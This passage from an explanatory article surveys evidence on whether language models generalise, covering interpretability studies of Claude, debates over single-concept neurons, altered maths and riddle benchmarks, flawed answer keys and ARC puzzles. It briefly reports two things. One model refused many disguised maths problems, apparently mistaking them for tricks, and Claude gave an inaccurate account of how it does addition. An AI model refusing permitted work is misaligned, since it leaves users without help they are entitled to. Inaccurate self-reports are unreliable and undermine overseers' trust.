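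Othello-GPT became a standard example of a network that learns about a world by predicting sequences. It doesn't show that such knowledge is complete or easy to reuse, and the Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested had gaps in their knowledge.

### Circuits in Claude

Large language models are much harder to analyse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original using 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. This let them draw a graph of how features contributed to an answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, not Claude itself, they checked its predictions by changing the same features in Claude.

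In one example, Claude had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph showed both a two-step path through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

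This test is useful even though nobody had checked whether the sentence was in the training data. If Claude had relied only on a stored sentence about Dallas, changing Texas to California should not have produced the capital of California. Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits directly through neurons, without a replacement model, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). On the same kind of question, they also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, and could change the answer by adjusting those neurons.

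Anthropic's 2026 experiments used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, to attach words to internal patterns. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defines the lens at layer ℓ as an average:

J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(L) / ∂h(ℓ) ]

Here h(ℓ) is the activity at that layer, h(L) is the activity at the last layer at the same or a later point in the text, and E is the average over 1,000 passages. The lens estimates how a small change inside the model tends to affect the words it writes, at that point or later in the text. It identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token.

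With this tool, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" while Claude answered separate questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Since the same change altered all four answers, they must have depended on a shared representation of the country rather than on four unconnected facts.

Other tasks didn't use these shared patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as Claude worked with a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. When the researchers removed the shared patterns altogether, Claude could do almost no multi-step reasoning, but it still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage about as well as before. It seems that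 a model can do familiar tasks with specialised machinery but still needs shared patterns to combine facts.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude could prepare a rhyme in advance. Given a line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that led naturally to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for a chosen word at the line break, and Claude ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. A model trained to predict the next token can evidently learn to prepare for later ones. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

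Researchers also tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same concepts in different languages. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the features for "small" and for finding opposites were the same in all three languages, while separate features represented the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. This is good evidence that Claude learned a relation that doesn't depend on particular words, although the task was familiar to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did.

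### Arithmetic by several routes

Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 differed from the one taught in school. One path estimated the sum at about 92, and another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. This works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no such procedure in the circuit. Claude probably learned to describe addition from explanations people write, and learned to do addition separately. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of whether it used a rule.

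The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also appeared in contexts that don't look like sums, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude could predict the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998. Using a fairly narrow piece of arithmetic in such different settings is a form of generalisation, even without a general procedure for carrying.

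In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, the study that described arithmetic as a bag of heuristics, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found a similar mixture in other models. They sorted neurons by the patterns that activated them, such as a number within a certain range. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a sum reduced accuracy more than switching off as many neurons chosen at random. The heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early in training, whereas the rule in the modular addition network gradually replaced memorised answers.

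The difference between a rule and a bag of heuristics can be subtle. The modular addition network also combines several waves to pick out the answer, and no single wave does so well by itself. But all the waves follow the same formula, which works for every pair of numbers. Separate heuristics have no such guarantee and may fail on inputs where too few of them apply.

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues raised a broader worry, the "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis. They compared two small networks that drew nearly the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and the researchers trained the other in the usual way to reproduce the finished picture. Changing a single parameter in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes. Similar changes to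 the other network usually just distorted the picture. The researchers suggested that large models might also store one idea in disconnected pieces and mix unrelated ideas together, which would make it harder for them to generalise or be creative.

The experiment shows that the same output can come from very different representations. It is weak evidence about language models, because the second network only had to reproduce one picture, which does not require learning how a mouth opens. A language model has to use the same concept in millions of different texts, which should favour at least some shared representations.

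### Neurons and single concepts

How well researchers can detect such problems depends partly on whether they can understand a network's parts. Anthropic (2023) described the usual view at the time that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In one image model, for instance, a neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional models to extract features, at the risk of studying something the original network doesn't do.

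In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly wrong. Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. The 90 per cent figure comes from a preliminary audit, and depends on what one counts as a single job and whether one includes weak activations. During training, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. This looks like a small step from the form of words to their meaning.

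A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons had a single or dominant function, although some had several functions of similar importance. Another model, given written descriptions of the neurons, could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The test compared these passages with random text, so it doesn't show that the descriptions could separate closely related concepts.

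Anthropic researchers reached a compatible result in November by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. But one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B added "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its contribution was consistent, but it corresponded to a name shared by two unrelated things.

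Understandable neurons also don't guarantee an understandable calculation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to the Goodfire work by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the rise in their error to 2.9 per cent or less. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't test the claim that most neurons have one job, but it shows how much work it may still take to understand a model even if the claim is true.

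Single-concept neurons would not show that a model follows general rules either. Each neuron in a bag of heuristics can have a clear function, while the modular addition network spreads its rule over hundreds of neurons. The recent findings mainly make it easier to look for rules and to see how a model combines its concepts to reach an answer.

### How much researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they could explain only a small part of what the model was doing, and they chose successful examples to publish. Their results therefore show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how often the model uses them.

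For a particular answer, though, this kind of evidence can be strong. It can show that an intermediate step matters and whether the model reuses it elsewhere. Researchers have found compact rules in some networks and patchworks in others, and Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used several paths for almost every prompt they studied. These findings fit Beckmann and Queloz's "motley mix". When researchers look for a rule and don't find one, the result is harder to interpret, because they may lack the right tool, as they did for modular multiplication.

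## Reworded, altered and adversarial questions

Anyone can change a question and see what happens to a model's answer, while few people can study the network's insides. If a problem asks for the sum of 47 eggs and 38 eggs, replacing the eggs with ceramic blanks should not change the answer, but moving the sum to base 9 should. A model that relies on familiar wording may change its answer in the first case or keep it the same in the second.

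Altering a question can also make it longer, harder or less clear, and any of these could lower a model's score. The best experiments therefore include a control, such as a harmless change of the same length or a group of people who answer both versions.

### New problems and new numbers

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By 2024, the best models could solve more than 95 per cent of its test questions, but the questions had been online for years. To check whether this had inflated the scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without using language models (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). In one problem, Lee buys six shares at 40 dollars each and wants a total profit of 24 dollars, so he has to sell them at 44 dollars each.

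The new problems, called GSM1k, were about as hard as the old ones in GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved slightly more new problems than old ones. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Some other models, especially in the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorised it. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6 per cent, solved more than half of the new problems. Memorisation therefore couldn't explain most of the correct answers.

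In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. An early Mistral model fell from 42 to 30.5 per cent, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0 to 94.9 per cent. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The researchers suggested that the models were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

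One problem with this conclusion is that 100 original questions give only a rough score. If a model has probability p of solving a question of this kind, its score on n independent questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.85 and n = 100, the standard error is about 0.036. A model that solves 85 per cent of such questions in the long run could easily score 81 or 89 per cent on a particular set of 100.

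Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a change too large to attribute to chance. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be statistically significant under some other reasonable assumptions.

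A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because 100 questions are too few to detect a small one. Długosz and colleagues also tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters. Still, drops after changing only the numbers in a question are weak evidence that language models only imitate, and this was already true for the best models in 2024.

Adding conditions to a question had a larger effect. In one example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents after that, so 60 minutes cost 31 dollars. In the hardest version, the rate drops to 30 cents after 25 minutes, and bills over 10 dollars get a 25 per cent discount, which brings the cost to 18 dollars. With two extra conditions like these, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 79.1 to 41.8 per cent. Some drop is expected because these questions are harder. But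 OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 94.0 per cent on them, slightly more than its 92.7 per cent on the simpler versions.

### Irrelevant facts

The same researchers got much larger drops by adding a statement that should not change the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The researchers called this set of questions GSM-NoOp because the added statement requires no operation.

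| Model (2024 or earlier) | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

These drops are far too large to be noise. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question that left out the irrelevant statement usually didn't help much. The models seem to have learned to turn every number in a word problem into a step of the calculation, which works well on school problems because they rarely contain numbers that aren't needed.

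Some of the questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. In one, someone buys ten loaves at 9 dollars each and ten muffins at 3 dollars each, and the model has to work out how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is 60 dollars, because giving food away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models compared only the food that was left and answered 39. This is wrong on a literal reading, but people usually mention a condition because it matters, and a careful pupil might make the same mistake. Without scores for people on the same questions, it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from wording like this.

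Qu and Gomes (2026) made 5,000 new GSM-NoOp questions for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, because the originals were never released. As a control, they also made matching questions in which the added sentence contained the same number but was only a neutral description. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, scored 95.0 per cent with no added sentence, 89.8 per cent with the neutral one and 78.0 per cent with the distracting one. Roughly a third of the drop therefore came from adding a sentence with a number in it, and the rest from what the distracting sentence seemed to imply.

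They then looked for where in the network the mistake arose. When the model got the distracting version wrong and the neutral version right, they copied its internal activity for the neutral question into its run on the distracting one. In the first 22 of the model's 80 layers, this fully restored the right answer's probability. By layer 36, it made almost no difference. Other experiments had shown that between these layers the model selects which operations to perform, so it was probably selecting the wrong operations and then performing them correctly.

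Qu and Gomes also corrected 51 per cent of the wrong answers by doubling the output of 134 attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens). Doubling a similar number of randomly chosen heads in other layers corrected 19 per cent, which suggests that some of the errors were near misses that almost any disturbance could reverse. The model seems to have a fairly general procedure for word problems and to do more than copy familiar solutions, but one step in that procedure, recognising which facts matter, is unreliable.

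Irrelevant facts also misled some models from 2025. *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school maths problems in Bangla, includes versions with one to four irrelevant details. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 often changed their reasoning to fit these details and reached wrong answers.

### Competition problems in disguise

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a different kind of alteration in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. One disguise put "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives. Another replaced words with their opposites. Others reversed the order of the words, or wrote every second line backwards. The prompt explained how to recover the original text for every disguise except "not not".

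On average, the disguises lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 per cent. Some open models lost about half their accuracy. These models did fairly well when the disguise replaced words, but often failed when it scattered individual letters. For instance, when the text of the 2024 problems ran up and down the columns of a grid, Gemini scored 65 per cent and Qwen3-30B scored close to zero.

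The low scores are weak evidence of poor mathematical ability. Most tokens contain several letters, so unscrambling single letters is difficult for a model whatever the subject. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, and unscrambling uses some of those tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to trick it.

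The high scores are more informative. GPT-5.4 evidently didn't need the usual wording to solve these problems, and small changes to the text would be unlikely to make it fail. However, once a model has decoded a problem, it has the original, which may be in its training data along with the answer. The test therefore shows that some models can handle unfamiliar wording, but it can't show that they would solve an unfamiliar problem.

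### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Changing the rules of a task makes a remembered answer wrong. In 2023, besides sums in unusual bases, Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested models on chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, and on a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero. The results were mixed in the same way as for the sums.

Letter-string analogies provide a similar test that requires very little background knowledge. If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "pqrs" change to? Most people answer "pqrt", because they see the change as moving the last letter forward by one, though "pqrd" is also defensible if the rule is to replace the last letter with d. Researchers can keep the rule but change the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that GPT models solved about 60 per cent of these puzzles with the ordinary alphabet and did worse when its letters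 were reordered. The models had great difficulty with an invented alphabet of symbols, while people had much less trouble with it.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to children. Everyone attempted the same five puzzles with ordinary letters, with Greek letters and with symbols. Suppose the symbols come in the order @ % ! ^ #. If "@ %" changes to "@ !", then "! ^" should change to "! #".

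| Group | Ordinary letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children aged 7 to 9 | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored much higher than the children on ordinary letters but clearly lower on symbols. The children's scores stayed about the same, as one would expect if they had learned a rule that doesn't depend on the alphabet.

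It is less clear what the models were missing. When Stevenson and colleagues asked them which symbol came one or two places before or after another, several made mistakes, especially with two places. A model that can't locate symbols in an unfamiliar list will fail the puzzle even if it understands the analogy. This doesn't explain every case, because Claude 3.5 could find the neighbouring symbols fairly well and still did worse on the analogies. The models could also write at most ten tokens, so they had no room to work through the list. They all date from 2024, and the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

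The same idea works with riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The usual explanation is that his horse is called Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 such pairs and gave each question ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested 100 people on six questions each.

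The models got 84.9 per cent of the real riddles right, but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5 per cent right, compared with 50.5 per cent of the real ones. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least. In 90.8 per cent of their mistakes on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't one.

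Memory seems to be part of the reason. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40 per cent of each real riddle, some models could continue up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is some of the best evidence that fairly recent models can imitate their training data when a question looks familiar.

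The test has two important limits. None of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the results describe a model's first response, which it might correct if it could check. The human comparison is also not quite fair, because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the horse called Friday can't be misled by remembering it. People do make this kind of mistake with familiar material. For example, many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the story is about Noah.

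Grammar can mislead models too. "She was so tired that she fell asleep" looks like "she was so glad that she came", but the tiredness causes the sleep in the first sentence, while coming makes her glad in the second. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on English sentences that share a form but differ in meaning. Performance fell by over 40 per cent, even for OpenAI's o1. English speakers learn such differences from everyday use, so the models' problem can't simply be a lack of English examples.

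### Stating a concept and using it

Researchers can also test whether a model can use a concept it can define. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but were much less reliable at recognising examples, writing their own or editing a text to fit the concept. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, but when asked, it identified the word as wrong.

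The researchers called this "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argued that a short exam question is a reasonable test of a person, because someone who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one, but a poor test of a model, which may have memorised the definition without learning how to apply it.

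This is a good reason to test whether a model can use a concept, but a model can understand a concept and still fail to use it. Rhyme depends on how words sound, which a text model can learn only indirectly. GPT-4o may have understood the rhyme scheme but been bad at finding rhymes, just as a person can understand long division and still get a calculation wrong. A fairer test would check such skills separately, as Stevenson and colleagues did when they asked the models for neighbouring symbols.

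### Human mistakes and output limits

People also make mistakes when small details change. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short descriptions of everyday situations with two possible endings. In one, a bowl of soup is on the stove, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. In another, the soup is on the table, so it gets colder even though the stove is on. The second version was much harder for both people and models.

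People chose the right ending 71 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They were also affected by details that shouldn't matter. If Ali turns around, whatever was north of Ali is still north, whether it's Chicago or a nearby painting. Yet people scored 64 per cent on such questions about distant places and 58 per cent on those about nearby objects. The mistakes weren't just carelessness, because when the researchers repeated questions with a second group, people often made the same mistakes, and some defended their wrong answers.

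GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90, both higher than people. Weaker models matched the pattern of human errors more closely. The researchers also changed the activity of neurons in some models. Neurons that responded to specific content, such as whether the object was a city or a painting, mattered more for the human-like pattern of answers than neurons that responded to the structure of the situation. Studdiford and Lupyan concluded that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

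People make similar mistakes, so one strange mistake doesn't prove that a model can't reason. But this similarity doesn't show that models generalise, since people may also be relying on familiar patterns. It also depends on the task. Children had no trouble with symbols in the letter puzzles, and people and models erred in opposite directions on the riddles.

Other failures come from the conditions of a test. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero.

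Alex Lawsen replied that a model can't list every move if the list is longer than its output limit, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they could write one. Lawsen is right about both problems, and failures caused by them should not have counted as failures of reasoning. But models had also failed on some puzzles with short solutions. And the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it.

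### Training on altered questions

If a model fails on an altered question, its developers can train it on more questions of that kind. Its score will probably rise, but it may have learned either the concept or how to spot one trick.

An early example is HANS, a set of sentence pairs that Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019 to test whether models can tell if one sentence implies another. Models trained on the usual data for this task had learned to predict an implication whenever the second sentence used only words from the first, so they labelled "the doctor was paid by the actor" as implying "the doctor paid the actor". Even BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored far below chance on most of the items where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

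When the researchers added sentences like those in HANS to the training data, the models did much better on HANS. Some of the improvement carried over to another test set and to kinds of sentence left out of the added data, but the results were uneven. The models had therefore learned something more general than the added examples, but they did not reliably grasp how word order affects meaning.

Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, on 10,000 maths problems with one extra condition, like the phone call with an additional rate. It became slightly better at new problems with one extra condition and worse at problems with two. This looks more like adjustment to a format than a better understanding of conditions. The researchers also took it as a sign that more training data will not improve reasoning, but that is a lot to conclude from one small model.

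In 2025, Minglai Yang and colleagues got a more encouraging result by training models on artificial maths problems full of irrelevant facts. The models became better at ignoring such facts, even in problems outside the range of their training data, though these still contained the same kind of distraction. Fascendini and colleagues leave open whether training on altered riddles would help, and whether any improvement would extend to other tasks. Safety training can also generalise less widely than the abilities it governs.

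A stronger experiment would train a model on one kind of alteration and test it on another that needs the same concept but calls for the opposite response. Suppose a model learns from GSM-NoOp to ignore the sentence about small kiwis. It may have learned to tell which facts matter, or only to skip any sentence that looks out of place. Testing it on the phone-call problems could show which, because their extra sentences change the answer. Similarly, a model trained on altered riddles should still be able to work out that the horse is called Friday.

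## Benchmarks built from unfamiliar tasks

An altered question still resembles the original, so a model may already have practised most of what it needs. The alternative is to write new tasks from scratch. Test designers must keep these tasks secret, since published tasks can end up in the next model's training data, and say how they differ from anything public. They must also have people attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, and make sure the answer key is right. The score must account for how much experience a test-taker needed, because trial and error can solve many problems given enough attempts.

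### Mistakes in the answer key

Physics benchmarks often fail the last condition. A team of physicists, mostly at Yale, checked questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In four of the benchmarks, they looked at the 250 questions on which the graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026. The model had made a real mistake on only 12 of them. On 95, the grader had rejected a correct answer, and on the other 143, the question or the answer key was flawed.

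One problem was to find the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top. The model answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18, but the grading program gave the model no credit. Another problem was to find the energy of a quantum magnet, but it didn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and their answers differ by a factor of four.

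That second question came from CritPt, a set of research-level problems that Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) introduced. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each problem. Ansari and colleagues still found flaws in 21 of the 56 they checked. GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32.3 per cent on 70 problems, but scored 87.5 per cent on the 54 that the team kept. Most of the difference seems to come from the marking, because the model scored 82.6 per cent before the team repaired any questions. However, the team had no access to the official answers, so it marked against its own.

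Some of the corrected scores need careful interpretation. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, the model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. But the physicists had dropped 86 of the 202 questions, and the average number of right answers fell from about 96 to 91. Dropping broken questions is reasonable, but the physicists examined only questions that the model had failed, so they couldn't find any where its answer matched an incorrect answer key. CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, allows a cleaner comparison. The physicists checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent.

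The model made one of its real mistakes on a question that asked for the sum of three numbers describing the symmetry of certain diagrams. In all four attempts, it correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals. Physicists usually need the reciprocals, so the model may have done the familiar calculation instead of the one requested.

### Chollet's grid puzzles

The best-known tests that use unfamiliar tasks come from the AI researcher François Chollet, who published the first version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, a program that needs millions of games to become good at chess is less intelligent than a person who plays equally well after a few hundred.

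*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle of this type, the first grid contains several shapes at different heights, and the second is the same but without the top and bottom shapes. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules draw only on "core knowledge", such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children usually acquire before the age of four.

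Language models did poorly on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computation. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), called this a surprising and important advance, and noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025.

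Practice probably explains part of this progress. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, believes that recent models have trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given grids of numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This is the usual colour code for ARC puzzles, but the prompt hadn't mentioned it. A company could produce training material by having a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, and then train on the reasoning that worked. A model can therefore become very familiar with this type of puzzle even when the test puzzles are kept secret to stop it from memorising the answers.

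### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid also doesn't show that a model found the rule the designers had in mind. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues studied this using puzzles from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), a simpler set organised around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right, compared with 73 per cent for people.

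However, o3 and Gemini each gave a wrong or unintended rule for about 27 per cent of their correct grids, compared with about 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least common colours, sort them by their code numbers and take the second smallest. This happened to give the right answer, but it has nothing to do with being in the middle and could fail if the colours had different code numbers.

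The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the models received numbers and people saw pictures. People might also have noticed patterns in the numbers if they had seen them. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave for correct grids.

When the models received pictures, the scores instead understated how well they grasped the rules. o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent. It evidently understood some puzzles but couldn't complete them, partly because the models had trouble working out the size of a grid from an image.

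Testing each rule on more grids makes it harder for a model to succeed with the wrong rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tested, solved at least one grid in 93.2 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2 per cent. Some of these failures could be slips, since a single wrong cell makes a grid wrong. A model that always inferred the right rule but slipped on one grid in ten would solve all ten in only about 35 per cent of puzzles (0.9¹⁰). The study also left out the leading commercial models.

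Mondorf and colleagues then examined Qwen's internal activity, which tended to be more similar for puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the rules were otherwise quite different. At the layer where this pattern was clearest, a puzzle was closer to one that needed the same operation than to one that didn't 73 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. This suggests that the model represents operations in a general way, but the researchers haven't yet changed these representations to see whether its answers depend on them.

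### Rules for invented languages

Benchmarks can also avoid confusion about the intended rule by stating it. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues gave models written rules for invented languages, without any examples of the output. The rules required text so unlike English that imitating familiar writing would give the wrong result. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning, running each 50 times on every rule. They also searched eight public training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

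The first test used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. Another included the same list but asked for a story in English. A model that merely repeated what was in its prompt would use the rare pairs in both stories. They typically made up 57 per cent of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's new-language stories and 0.2 per cent in its English ones.

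In a second test, the models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When also told to make the two verbs unrelated in meaning, the models chose less similar verbs.

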